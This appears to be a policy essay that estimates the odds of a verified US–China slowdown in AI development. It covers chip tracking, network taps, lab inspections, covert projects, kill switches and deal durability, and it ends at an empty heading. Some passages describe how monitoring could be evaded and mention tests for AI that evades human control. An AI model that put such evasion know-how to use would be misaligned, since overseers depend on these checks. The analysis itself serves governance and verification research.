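American policy can still change suddenly. Kokotajlo points out that the Trump administration went from opposing almost all AI regulation to ordering a stop to the deployment of Anthropic's Claude, over fears that users could break its safeguards. The order shows that frightened officials will interfere with a leading company. However, it didn't require the president to set aside his pride or China to agree to anything, so it is weak evidence of whether he would accept foreign inspectors. A commenter on *additional research for plan a*, a follow-up by the AI Futures Project, bluntly concedes that Plan A "probably won't happen" because it depends on the American government changing course. The commenter expects political will to grow as AI affects more of the world, but perhaps too late.

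### A deal first, or American regulation first

Wagman thinks the success of restraint at home may depend on agreement with China, because the United States would lose its advantage if American companies slowed down and Chinese ones didn't. Plan A also puts a deal first. Kokotajlo now prefers to start with American regulation, see what China does, and negotiate if it races ahead.

As a first step, he suggests requiring the leading companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and training, which now take perhaps half. Officials could check this without knowing much about AI. He guesses that it would slow progress by 25 to 50%, and he expects customers to benefit from lower prices. He thinks China would also slow down, because much of its progress comes from copying. Chinese companies see which American methods succeed, train their models on the outputs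 of American ones (distillation), and probably benefit from espionage. Astral Codex Ten also finds that most advances by one country soon reach the other.

Kokotajlo admits that China might catch up a little. It could catch up a lot if its researchers rely less on copying than he thinks. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, says they are "incredibly inventive" even with far less computing power, and thinks breakthroughs in safety may come from China.

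Kokotajlo changed his mind partly because of Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise its scenario. Ngo expects AI to cause so much political trouble inside each country that both governments become cautious. He also objects that people who treat a race as inevitable help to cause one, because they make anyone who proposes cooperation look naive. In the stag hunt, if talk of a race lowered Washington's confidence in Chinese restraint from 60% to 50%, below the 57% threshold, racing would become the better choice even though nothing in China had changed. Carlsmith warns that assuming the other side will defect can be self-fulfilling.

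Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* supports Ngo with evidence that the American story of a race may rest on misconceptions about China's aims. Mowshowitz also dislikes the story, but replies that policymakers in Washington already think in these terms and would have dismissed a scenario that ignored the two countries' distrust of each other. Both can be right, because an accurate description of the present can still make the future worse.

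Starting with domestic regulation adds another route to a deal between the United States and China. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about such regulation because a government already exists to write and enforce it, while no authority can do the same for both countries. But an American law might also satisfy voters and remove the pressure for a treaty. Plan A generally gives a slowdown through domestic regulation better odds than the plan itself. On those odds, many American slowdowns would evidently end without a deal. A forecaster should therefore raise the estimate only modestly if Congress passes a strict law.

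### The case for narrower cooperation

Several specialists on China think a broad slowdown is the wrong goal. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks binding, enforceable agreements are "probably not possible right now". He proposes an approach he calls AI safety in parallel, in which each country would reduce the risks for its own reasons and the two would exchange methods for detecting dangerous AI abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. American officials would learn from China's experience of registering and testing models, and Chinese officials would learn from America's longer history of safety research.

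Some of this knowledge could also help a rival build stronger systems. Sheehan's rule of thumb is to share a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. His colleague Scott Singer would let the two sides discuss how to organise red teams, the groups that try to make a model misbehave before release, but not share the prompts that extract sensitive data or specialist knowledge of biology. Zhang and Du add that the United States has a security interest in containing AI-driven cyberattacks before they spread through software both countries use, and that it can do so without slowing its own AI development.

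Singer calls a grand bargain that leads to a broad détente in AI competition "neither realistic nor desirable". Both he and Sheehan reject trading looser chip controls for Chinese promises on safety. Singer says the 2024 talks in Geneva failed partly because the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted the controls lifted. Sheehan doubts that a government would do serious safety work if it agreed to the work only as a concession. If Washington follows their advice, a cooperative slowdown will become less likely, because looser chip controls are one of the few things it could offer Beijing in exchange for a limit on AI development.

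Wagman's proposal goes further than these talks but stops short of a speed limit. The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and on which kinds of development they would slow or stop if the signs appeared. Leaders who doubt the danger could sign this more easily, because they would expect never to have to slow down. For the same reason, forecasters could learn little from a signature until a warning sign appeared and both countries kept to the agreement.

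None of these specialists gives a probability, but they know Chinese politics better than the AI forecasters do, so their judgement should lower any estimate for the next year or two. They say less about 2029, and Sheehan acknowledges that his modest approach may not be enough and that both countries would then have to adapt quickly. Exchanges between safety experts could make that easier, since officials who already understood each other's tests would need less time to negotiate a limit. But the exchanges could also let leaders look responsible while the race continued. I expect the first effect to matter more if there is a serious accident, and the second if there isn't.

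### Why some people who fear AI would still oppose a deal

Carlsmith supports serious efforts at restraint, but his most salient concern is that international restraint could concentrate power. Inside one country, a regulator such as the Federal Aviation Administration can certify aircraft without building any, and can read a company's secrets without passing them to competitors. Hostile countries have no neutral body to do this. If the United States had to prove to an international agency that its next model was safe, it would assume that its methods would soon reach China.

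Governments could avoid this problem by sharing everything, by merging their work into a single project, or by letting one dominant country decide for the rest. The last two would give very few people extraordinary power. Plan A proposes the first, partly to keep power spread out. Carlsmith acknowledges that unrestrained development could concentrate power too, but he doubts that people who want restraint for safety should assume it also reduces that risk. He also worries that democracies could lose their advantage to authoritarian states.

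Even a successful slowdown would delay the benefits of AI. Carlsmith discusses an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that, for people alive today, only a fairly short slowdown is worthwhile, because safe superintelligence might save many of them from dying. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith assumes a further 0.1% annual chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. He estimates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives future generations. He thinks a slowdown could easily meet this threshold for several years, but perhaps not for decades. These objections are therefore stronger against MIRI's long halt than against a slowdown of a few years, and negotiators might win over some opponents by making a deal temporary.

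### Which beliefs matter most

The game can also show roughly how much each belief matters. In the first row below, Washington thinks that it has an 80% chance of winning the race and that a deal would hold. Each later row changes one belief. The right-hand column gives the risk from racing above which Washington would want a verified deal, so a lower figure makes agreement more likely.

| What Washington believes | Risk above which it wants a deal |
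|---|---|
| Starting case | 24% |
| It would win only half of all races | Any risk |
| It would win 95% of races | 32% |
| Losing is as bad as extinction | 15% |
| A shared order is worth only 50, close to losing | 48% |
| A slowdown only halves the risk, instead of cutting it by four-fifths | 33% |
| The deal has a 48% chance of collapsing into an even race | 38% |

Governments don't calculate like this, and other values would give other thresholds, but the relative size of the effects is informative. Hostility to sharing the future with China raises the threshold most, more than doubling it, so a president who became frightened of AI might still refuse a deal if he regarded any Chinese influence as a defeat. Doubt about whether a deal would last has the next largest effect. Better evidence that extra time makes AI safer would lower the threshold, and so would a smaller American lead.

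As America's lead shrinks, Washington has less to give up, but Beijing has more reason to think it can win without a deal. Agreement is least likely when both expect to win, because each then needs to see a large risk before it prefers a tie. This may be close to the present situation, since Trump says America is ahead and intends to stay ahead, while Chinese leaders, if Kokotajlo reads them correctly, expect time to favour them. An accident that frightened both governments could overcome this reluctance, as could clear evidence that neither would win by much.

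## Judging whether compliance could be checked and the deal would last

Fear might lead both governments to negotiate, but each would still need to be able to catch the other cheating, and the agreement would have to last after the fear faded. Researchers have worked mostly on detecting cheating. The AI Futures Project wrote supplements to *AI 2040* on verification and on covert projects (AI development that one party hides from the others in breach of a deal), and several small teams are building the devices the plan needs. There is much less work on what would make a deal last ten years.

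### Counting the chips

Anyone can copy software in seconds, so nearly every verification scheme starts with hardware. A government would struggle to hide one of the largest AI supercomputers, because each contains more than 100,000 chips, costs billions of dollars and uses as much electricity as a medium-sized city (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025).

Plan A starts with chip production. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) estimates that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. The United States and China would order chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries would track the shipments. China's own factories would need the closest monitoring, because Beijing could tell one of them to divert part of its output. Friedman adds that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands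 also have leverage over the supply chain and would want something in return for cooperating.

Controlling new chips soon becomes more important than finding hidden ones. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*. If one side hid chips that made up 1.5% of that capacity, their share would fall at that rate to about 0.5% after one year and 0.04% after three. The hidden chips would still be as powerful as before, however, and their share wouldn't shrink at all if a deal also stopped chip production.

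Existing chips are harder to account for. In the scenario Hamamoto describes, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million, declare them first. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power.) Within a year, every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents, has accounted for its holdings. Investigators still can't trace about 1% of past sales, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or because owners scrapped the chips. Satellite images then help them find half the missing compute in data centres, and both governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who comes forward with the rest.

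Scott Alexander, summarizing the scenario in *Introducing Plan A*, says the governments could find 98.5% of chips. In the scenario itself, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. The declaration thresholds imply a world total of about 280 million H100-equivalents, so a missing 1.5% would be about four million, enough for forty supercomputers of 100,000 chips each.

Outsiders can't track anywhere near 98.5% of chips by themselves. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found more than 500 machines in public data and estimated that these made up 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. In April 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, corrected an error that had inflated its estimate of the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. The error was more than three times the 1.5% of chips that Plan A could miss. Reaching 98.5% therefore depends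 on both governments opening their companies' sales records, and on the companies having kept those records honestly.

The governments would then move the chips to licensed data centres, which Alexander calls whitesites, and let the other side's auditors in. According to 80,000 Hours, about 99% of the compute that matters is in data centres large enough to declare. Money is unlikely to be the obstacle, because the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion in total and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

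### Smuggled chips and covert projects

The black market is the best evidence of how easily chip controls can be evaded. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, cites a June 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The top of that range is more than ten times the bottom, which shows that nobody is counting the chips well.

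Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the world's AI compute, so Nvidia's sales records would be the natural place to start checking compliance. But those records show only who first bought each chip, and smugglers can resell chips far from the first buyer's address.

Chip smuggling might be easier to stop under a deal than it is today. Current American rules try to keep chips out of China, where buyers want them badly and the authorities have little reason to help the United States. Under a deal, both governments would want the chips found, and a reseller could collect a reward for handing over records. None of this would help if a government itself were cheating, because a covert state project could protect its smugglers and conceal their names.

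The AI Futures Project calculates that a country that hid 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage. One of the plan's defenders, commenting on Mowshowitz's review, explains why. A covert project would struggle to stay hidden, and it could hardly use the best legal AIs for its research because monitors would notice. It would also have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal, even if the country had prepared to divert the chips in advance. The scenario estimates a less than 10% chance that such a project stays hidden and advances fast enough to win, and concludes that cheating would not be worth it.

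A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog makes the good objection that China could gain from joining the deal and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the deal would slow America in the meantime. If the project has a 10% chance of winning, whether cheating is worthwhile depends on what happens in the other 90% of cases. If the project fails and nobody finds out, the cheater has lost little more than the cost of the chips. If winning would help the cheater about as much as exposure would hurt it, cheating is a bad bet only if the chance of exposure is above 10%.

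The longer a covert project runs, the more likely inspectors are to discover it. If they have a 20% chance of finding it each year, a ten-year project has only an 11% chance of staying hidden throughout. If the yearly chance is 5%, it has a 60% chance. A yearly chance as low as 5% is plausible, since the Soviet biological weapons programme ran in secret for almost twenty years. But a covert AI project may be easier to detect, because it would need hundreds of thousands of chips and the electricity to run them.

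The modelling behind these estimates is at an early stage. In *additional research for plan a*, the AI Futures Project says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain. It expects further work to improve the analysis considerably.

### Telling training from customer use

Once the chips are in known buildings, inspectors need to know what they are doing. In training, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model's internal numbers. In inference, each group of chips mostly receives a question and sends back an answer, so much less data passes between machines. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* asks whether governments could use this difference to block training while letting customers keep using AI models, and rates several methods by whether engineers could install them securely with a year's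 notice.

| Method | How it works | Possible with a year's notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing fast links | Chips can no longer exchange updates quickly enough to train together | Yes |
| Bandwidth limiters | A device caps the data that each connection can carry | Yes, down to 100 kilobits a second |
| Recomputing outputs | Inspectors rerun some of the work and compare the results | Probably, but hidden messages might still take up more than 1% of traffic |
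| Memory wipes | Inspectors regularly erase the machines so that no half-trained model survives | Maybe impractical, since they must erase more than 99.99% of the memory |
| Proof of work or memory | Machines perform set tasks that leave little capacity for secret work | Probably |

The bandwidth limit is a simple measure that would greatly slow the exchange of training updates. A model with a trillion internal numbers, each stored as one byte, takes up 8 trillion bits, so sending one full update at 100 kilobits a second would take about two and a half years. Researchers have learned to train models with rarer, heavily compressed updates, but even with hundredfold compression each exchange would take nine days. The same connection could carry around 2,000 words of text a second, though it couldn't carry video.

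Network taps are more precise. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which a device on the cable records the data going in and out of a group of machines. The operator commits to the record in advance, for instance with a short digital fingerprint, so that it can't alter the record later. Inspectors then pick records at random and rerun the computations in a sealed room with no outside connection. The results will match the records if the machines were using an approved model to answer customers, but some won't match if the machines were secretly training.

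Inspectors can reduce their work by checking records at random. If they rerun one record in a thousand, an operator who falsifies 1,000 records has a 37% chance of escaping detection (0.999^1000), and one who falsifies 5,000 has less than a 1% chance. A large training run would involve far more than 5,000 records.

The two governments wouldn't need a chip that both trust, though many people had assumed they would. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes the same kind of system, in which each side secures only a few simple devices of its own. The alternatives are less mature. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current forms of confidential computing, in which a chip certifies which program it is running, typically can't handle the largest models. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let an operator prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the data, have been many orders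 of magnitude slower than the calculation itself, though researchers have narrowed the gap over the past two years.

All of these methods work only on machines that inspectors know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which proposes recording all of a cluster's traffic, does not cover undeclared compute. Even a perfect tap in every licensed data centre would only keep a covert project from using those machines, and the project could continue elsewhere.

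Alexander says the monitoring technology could be ready in one to two years. He has recommended grants to organisations that are building it, so he knows the field but also has a stake in its success. The engineers' progress reports are less encouraging. *Fides*, which describes an open-source test version of a network tap, reports that the hardware firm Amodo Design graded four of the 17 strands of work the tap approach needs as active, six as not started and seven as not on track. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, asks whether manufacturers could make enough taps in time, and says the work urgently needs more engineers.

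Both can be right, because the estimate of one to two years assumes a funded effort and the present effort is small. In the scenario, all new training also stops during the first year while inspectors fit the devices. The inspectors start by checking that nobody is training anything, which they could do with the cruder methods in the table. Later they have to tell permitted training from forbidden training, which is harder. A forecaster should therefore put the chance of adequate technology considerably higher for a deal in 2029 than for one next year, and higher still if governments start paying for it soon.

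The taps also raise a privacy problem. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on the AI Futures Project's scenario, points out that governments with physical access to the traffic of nearly every AI could read almost anything that people and businesses ask. The plan would guarantee that nobody stores customers' requests, but only on up to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would be worse under the plans without a deal, and that Plan A would still work with a much larger share of computing power kept private. Voters who dislike the taps could still make the deal harder to pass and easier for a later president to abandon.

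### What MIRI's limits would require

MIRI's draft treaty would have inspectors check that no training run uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. This rule is clearer than Plan A's ceiling on capability because the limit is a specific number, whereas experts can disagree about how capable a model is.

The clear rule is harder to police because its limit is low. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in real training, so 1,000 of them would reach the limit in about a month. Plan A would require owners to declare their chips only if they had about 2,800 or more, and that many could reach the limit in ten days. MIRI's inspectors would therefore have to find much smaller groups of chips than Plan A covers, and even smaller groups would become dangerous as algorithms improve.

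*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* predicts that checking a model's total training compute, or the split between training and inference, would not be enough to catch covert development. This counts against MIRI's threshold if inspectors check nothing else, and against Kokotajlo's suggestion that companies devote 80% of their compute to customers. MIRI's technical design would check more than its threshold requires, because its taps would identify each separate step of a model's work.

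MIRI's restrictions on research would be the hardest part to check. A better training method can fit on a page of mathematics, and a small team can test it on a few machines. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews, on watching where well-known researchers work, and on whistleblowers. The United Nations paper lists whistleblower protection among the tools of verification, and in the United States, at least, a law could provide it. Checking is easier under Plan A, because companies must publish their research and keeping it secret is itself a violation. But publication also gives every new idea to a covert project. MIRI's restrictions would slow such a project's research more if they worked, but they would make cheating harder to detect.

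### Inspectors instead of devices

In August 2026 Choussat and Khoja proposed "whole-lab inspection" as an alternative to this hardware. American inspectors would work inside China's leading AI companies, and Chinese inspectors would work inside America's. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything. They could also question employees, watch them work and walk through the data centres. AI companies already log their experiments, and most of them record employees' screens and keystrokes, so Choussat and Khoja expect the main technical step to be giving inspectors read-only accounts.

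The proposal answers a common objection to monitoring devices, which is that a government determined to cheat might extract the secret keys a chip uses to identify itself, or flip its bits with a laser. Such a government would find it much harder to fool inspectors who can compare a company's electricity use with its experiment logs and then ask an engineer what a job was for. Inspectors would begin with the jobs that use the most compute. They could also enforce rules that are hard to check with a network tap, such as a limit on how long an AI may work alone, or a ban on practice tasks that teach it to do AI research.

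The inspections needed to check compliance would reveal nearly everything, and Coe and Vaynman found that rivals usually refuse inspections that would reveal too much. Choussat and Khoja reply that AI companies already leak badly, through staff who change jobs, bribed insiders and hackers, so inspections would reveal little that the companies could have kept secret. This is convincing for training methods, but less so for the layout and defences of a data centre, which an attacker would need to know in a war, or for military work that uses the same machines.

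Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* takes nearly the opposite approach, in which the two sides would agree on a narrow set of claims to check and keep everything else private, including model weights and customer data. Amodo would combine its devices with spies, whistleblowers and audits, so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them at once. Amodo builds these devices, so it has an interest in governments wanting them, but its advice to combine methods is sound.

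A deal could rely on people to check compliance at first and add devices later. Choussat and Khoja expect a slowdown to give the two countries time to develop better tools. If their argument holds, the lack of finished hardware lowers the chance of a deal much less than the lack of political will does. But a US president would have to be willing to let Chinese officials read an American company's files from the first month.

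### How long a deal would last

Forecasters can express the deal's durability as a hazard rate, the chance that it collapses in a given year if it hasn't collapsed already. If the hazard rate h stays constant, the chance that the deal lasts n years is (1 − h)^n.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
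| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

A deal with a 5% risk of failing each year has a 60% chance of lasting the decade that Plan A needs. At 10% a year, the chance is 35%. Many people would describe both as deals that probably hold from one year to the next, so a forecaster should choose the yearly number carefully. The 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years that Friedman cites from Plan A corresponds to about 6.3% a year. At that rate, a halt on MIRI's timescale would have a 27% chance of lasting twenty years.

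The risk will vary from year to year. An American election is an obvious danger, given that a new president withdrew the United States from the Iran deal little more than two years after it took effect. If the risk is 3% in an ordinary year and 15% in a year when a president takes office, a deal that runs from 2030 to 2039 would have a 57% chance of surviving (0.97^8 × 0.85^2), because it would pass through two such years, 2033 and 2037.

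Uncertainty about the hazard rate also affects the estimate. Suppose a deal is equally likely to be sturdy, with a 2% yearly risk of collapse, or fragile, with a 20% risk. Its chance of lasting ten years is 46%, the average of 82% for a sturdy deal and 11% for a fragile one. Applying the average yearly risk of 11% throughout would give 31%, which is too low because fragile deals tend to fail early, leaving mostly sturdy ones. For the same reason, confidence in a deal should grow the longer it survives. After five years, the chance that this deal is sturdy would have risen from 50% to 73%.

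Better verification would lower the hazard rate by preventing false alarms and making cheating less tempting, but it can't remove the risk. Friedman observes that monitoring can reveal whether a state is meeting its obligations, but gives the state no reason to keep meeting them once the balance of power has changed. Three developments during the deal would put it under particular strain.

### Better algorithms

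Every rule about chips depends on dangerous AI needing a lot of them. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also puts the improvement in algorithmic efficiency at about threefold a year. If that continues, a covert project with a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal could match their pre-deal models in just over three years. Catching up would take ten years if efficiency improved by only about 1.4 times a year.

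The AI Futures Project's estimate of more than a decade therefore depends on slowing algorithmic progress to well below its present rate. The estimate has some support. A covert project would have to do more than match the models of 2029 to win, and progress should slow when inspectors control most of the chips, because researchers usually need large experiments to find out which ideas work. One participant in the AI Futures Project's launch discussion guesses that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Still, a forecaster who expects algorithms to keep improving threefold a year should expect covert projects to become dangerous within a few years of the deal.

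Ordinary laboratories become a concern later. Alexander warns that once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI, no deal between governments that distrust each other can work, because anyone could hide the few machines needed. Cutting the number of chips needed from 100,000 to 100 requires a thousandfold improvement in training efficiency. That would take a little over six years if efficiency triples each year, and about twenty years if it grows 1.4 times a year. Better chips would shorten both periods.

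Plan A would steer companies toward larger training runs and away from cleverer methods, because governments can switch off a data centre but can't withdraw an algorithm once people know it. One critic in the launch discussion thinks this is far too weak while researchers remain free to publish. He or she would put Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones, let only vetted researchers see advanced work, and make spreading it a serious crime. Kokotajlo answered that such secrecy would have some benefits but would damage public understanding of the risks, though he is open to it if there is enough political will. Another participant raised the harder problem that if the American and Chinese governments shared an extremely efficient algorithm and kept it from everyone else, each could still run it secretly.

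A different proposal in the same discussion would restrict chips much more heavily and let algorithms improve. Its supporter thinks this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Another participant ranks it among about five plans that can compete with Plan A. Restricting chips this way would slow research that needs large experiments and avoid the largest danger that Plan A creates for itself.

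### Compute built up during the deal

That danger is the build-up of compute, which Tom Davidson compares to dry tinder. If the deal collapsed in 2033, a takeoff would begin with about a hundred times the pre-deal compute, or ten thousand times if it collapsed in 2040. Forethought reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes a takeoff about five times faster. At that rate, a takeoff that would have lasted a year without the deal would last about two weeks after a collapse in 2033, and less than a day after one in 2040.

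The result depends heavily on the rule. Kokotajlo's looser guess, a threefold speed-up for each tenfold increase, turns the same year into about six weeks in 2033 and four or five days in 2040. A reply to the Forethought essay also points out that some steps take a fixed time, however many chips are available. If each attempt takes a week to show a result and researchers need ten attempts in a row, the takeoff can't take less than ten weeks. With enough compute, they could run many attempts at once, which would shorten some chains of experiments but not all. So the estimate of less than a day is probably too short, but even six weeks would leave governments almost no time to react.

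The proposal's main answer to a collapse of the deal, as Mowshowitz notes, is "mutually assured compute destruction", which means destroying the data centres built since the deal began. The United States and China could hold kill switches for each other's machines. They could also build where the other could easily reach, with China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, the United States and Canada would move to seize the Chinese machines, and China would destroy them first. Nobody would have to bomb a city, and both sides would be back roughly where they started.

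If compute has grown ten-thousandfold by 2040, returning to the level before the deal would require destroying 99.99% of it. If 1% survived, the world would still have a hundred times as much compute as it did then, enough to make a takeoff 25 times faster by the paper's rule. Destroying 98.5% of chips would therefore fall far short, though tracking that share might be enough.

The arrangement could also start the crisis it is meant to contain. Friedman warns that a country that expects to lose its data centres has a reason to use or move them first, and that a false alarm could set off the destruction. He also objects that the arrangement treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, though their governments might refuse. Radar gives a fairly clear signal that nuclear missiles are in the air, whereas *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* expects the sign of an AI takeoff to be a panel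 of experts who disagree. It also suggests that a country whose economy relied less on AI might destroy everyone's data centres to get ahead, and that Chinese leaders would worry about leaving the switch to an unstable American president.

These dangers grow with the economy. By the late 2030s in the scenario, AI does most of the world's work, so pulling the switch would ruin the country that pulled it. The threat of pulling it can deter a government from openly leaving the deal, but it is much less useful against a small violation, because no president would wreck the economy over one suspicious experiment, and a patient cheater would know that.

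### Disputes without rules

Most disputes would be over smaller matters than leaving the deal, such as whether a line of research is safe. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company in 2031 makes progress on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators think the research is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents argue, bargain and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. In general, a practice becomes illegal everywhere if most nations, weighted by their bargaining power, consider it unsafe.

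The critic in the AI Futures Project discussion considers the deal incomplete because it specifies in detail how the countries would watch each other and how they could destroy each other's machines, but includes almost nothing about how they would settle a dispute before it reached that point. The World Trade Organization has a dispute procedure so that its members don't have to settle every disagreement by strength alone. Governments may refuse to sign an agreement whose only remedy for a failed negotiation is to ruin both economies. The gap would be hard to fill, because China and the United States would each reject a panel on which the other could outvote it.

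Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and thinks it chose well. He would welcome a better set of rules, but argues that even improvising case by case, with research in the open, would be a large improvement on the present. He is probably right that rough cooperation is better than none, but this doesn't address whether countries would sign the deal or how likely it is to collapse each year. Every dispute that reaches the presidents could make the deal fail, and AI research could produce several such disputes a year.

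Friedman would start smaller, with narrow obligations, limited inspections, outside arbitration and a notice period before either country could leave. A notice period is easy to write and would give both sides time to calm down, but also time to prepare for a race. These rules could be worth having even if they didn't prevent every crisis. If they cut the yearly risk of collapse from 6.3% to 4%, the deal's chance of lasting ten years would rise from 52% to 66%.

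## Combining the parts into one probability

A deal can last ten years only if both governments first want it, agree to it and find a way to check it. The chance of the whole sequence is the product of the chances of its parts, provided that each is a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that the earlier ones have happened. A forecaster can write a cooperative slowdown as four steps:

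P(success) = P(W) × P(B | W) × P(V | W, B) × P(L | W, B, V)

W means that Washington seriously seeks a deal, early enough for it to take effect before the takeoff. B means that Beijing agrees, V that verification is good enough for both sides to rely on, and L that the deal lasts ten years. The vertical bar means "given".

Conditioning on the earlier steps makes a large difference to the probabilities. P(B | W), the chance that Beijing agrees if Washington is already seeking a deal, may be far above the chance that Beijing would agree today, because Chinese leaders would probably also have noticed whatever changed the president's mind. Verification depends on the earlier steps too. Human inspectors could start before the monitoring devices are ready, but Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that existing data centres would then have to stay off while a crash programme spent perhaps 6 to 18 months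 setting up monitored ones. Only badly frightened governments would accept such a shutdown, so the chance of adequate verification depends on how much they want a deal as well as on the engineering.

### Two illustrative cases

The numbers below are illustrations, not forecasts. The cautious column uses values that a sceptical reader of the evidence might choose, and the hopeful column uses those a more optimistic reader might.

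| Step | Cautious case | Hopeful case | Hopeful ÷ cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington seeks a deal in time | 30% | 60% | 2.0 |
| Beijing agrees | 40% | 70% | 1.75 |
| Verification is adequate | 50% | 80% | 1.6 |
| The deal lasts ten years | 50% | 70% | 1.4 |
| All four | 3% | 24% | 7.8 |

The cautious case is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 3%, and the hopeful case is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 24%. The two readers differ by at most a factor of two on any step, but the hopeful total is eight times the cautious one. Each reader might find all of the other's inputs reasonable and still think the other's total absurd.

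The midpoints of the four ranges multiply to just under 10%, which is within the 5 to 20% that Plan A gives. But Plan A's range is for the chance that the plan happens, and the paper treats the plan's later collapse as a separate risk. A like-for-like comparison therefore leaves out the last step, which covers that collapse. The cautious case is then 6%, near the bottom of Plan A's range, and the hopeful case is 34%, well above the top.

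The chain also leaves out the failure that worries Kokotajlo most. He thinks that if Plan A fails once it is in force, the most likely reason is that regulators approve an AI they wrongly believe to be safe, probably in the early years. He ranks a breakdown of the deal second. L accounts only for a breakdown, so a 24% chance of success, as the chain defines it, includes some futures that end very badly.

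### Why long chains tend to give low answers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thinks people shouldn't estimate probabilities in this way at all. His main example in *The multiple stage fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave him about a 50% chance at each (0.5^6 = 1.6%). By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at about 75%, and Trump won the nomination.

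A low estimate in 2015 may have been reasonable. Silver's mistake, on this account, was to judge the later stages as if Trump were still the candidate of 2015. A Trump who had already won four stages would be a much stronger candidate than Silver had believed, so Silver should have given him better odds at the fifth. Yudkowsky thinks people rarely adjust enough for a success they have only imagined. They also overlook other routes to the same result. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that Trump collected enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that was supposed to be the sixth.

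People also prefer middling probabilities, because 95% sounds overconfident. Anyone can therefore lower an estimate by adding steps. Suppose a sceptic accepts the hopeful case but adds that Congress must approve, Taiwan must cooperate, the companies must hand over their records and the two armies must not object. At 70% each, these four conditions cut the total from 24% to under 6%. But if Washington and Beijing had already agreed and found a way to check each other, they would already have overcome most of these obstacles. At 95% each, the conditions cut the total only to 19%.

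The best-known example about AI is the essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). It estimates the chance that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, by multiplying the probabilities of ten steps. Five are technical: algorithms (60%), fast learning (40%), running costs below $25 an hour (16%), good cheap robots (60%) and enough chips and electricity (46%). These multiply to about 1.1%. The other five are avoiding derailment by regulation (70%), delays that AI itself causes (90%), war (70%), pandemics (90%) and an economic depression (95%), which multiply to 38%. All ten multiply to 0.4%.

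They acknowledged that a framework with ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and invited readers to substitute their own numbers. The ten steps would have to average 79% for the combined probability to reach even 10%, and 93% for it to reach 50%. They defended the framework by saying they had kept the steps general enough to cover different kinds of AI, and had made each one conditional on the steps before it. For instance, they assumed that a world on course for such AI would build chip factories much faster than today's world, but would also run a greater risk of war.

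Their conditions still look incomplete. They gave war a 30% chance of derailing progress, partly because a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could shut down most of the world's AI chip production. But that estimate applies after chip production has already grown enormously, and an industry that large would probably depend much less on Taiwan. Critics have also pointed out that the list includes five events that could hold AI back but none that could push it forward, such as a government race. If there were three such events, each with a 5% chance of putting a world that was behind schedule back on track, the estimate would rise from 0.4% to more than 14%.

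Nobody can score the forecast until 2043, but it already looks much too low. The members of the AI Futures Project now expect AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027, and such AI would presumably help with the remaining steps, including making computing cheaper and robots better. The mistake was not due to ignorance, since Sanders worked at OpenAI and had won prizes in several forecasting contests.

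### The case for using a chain anyway

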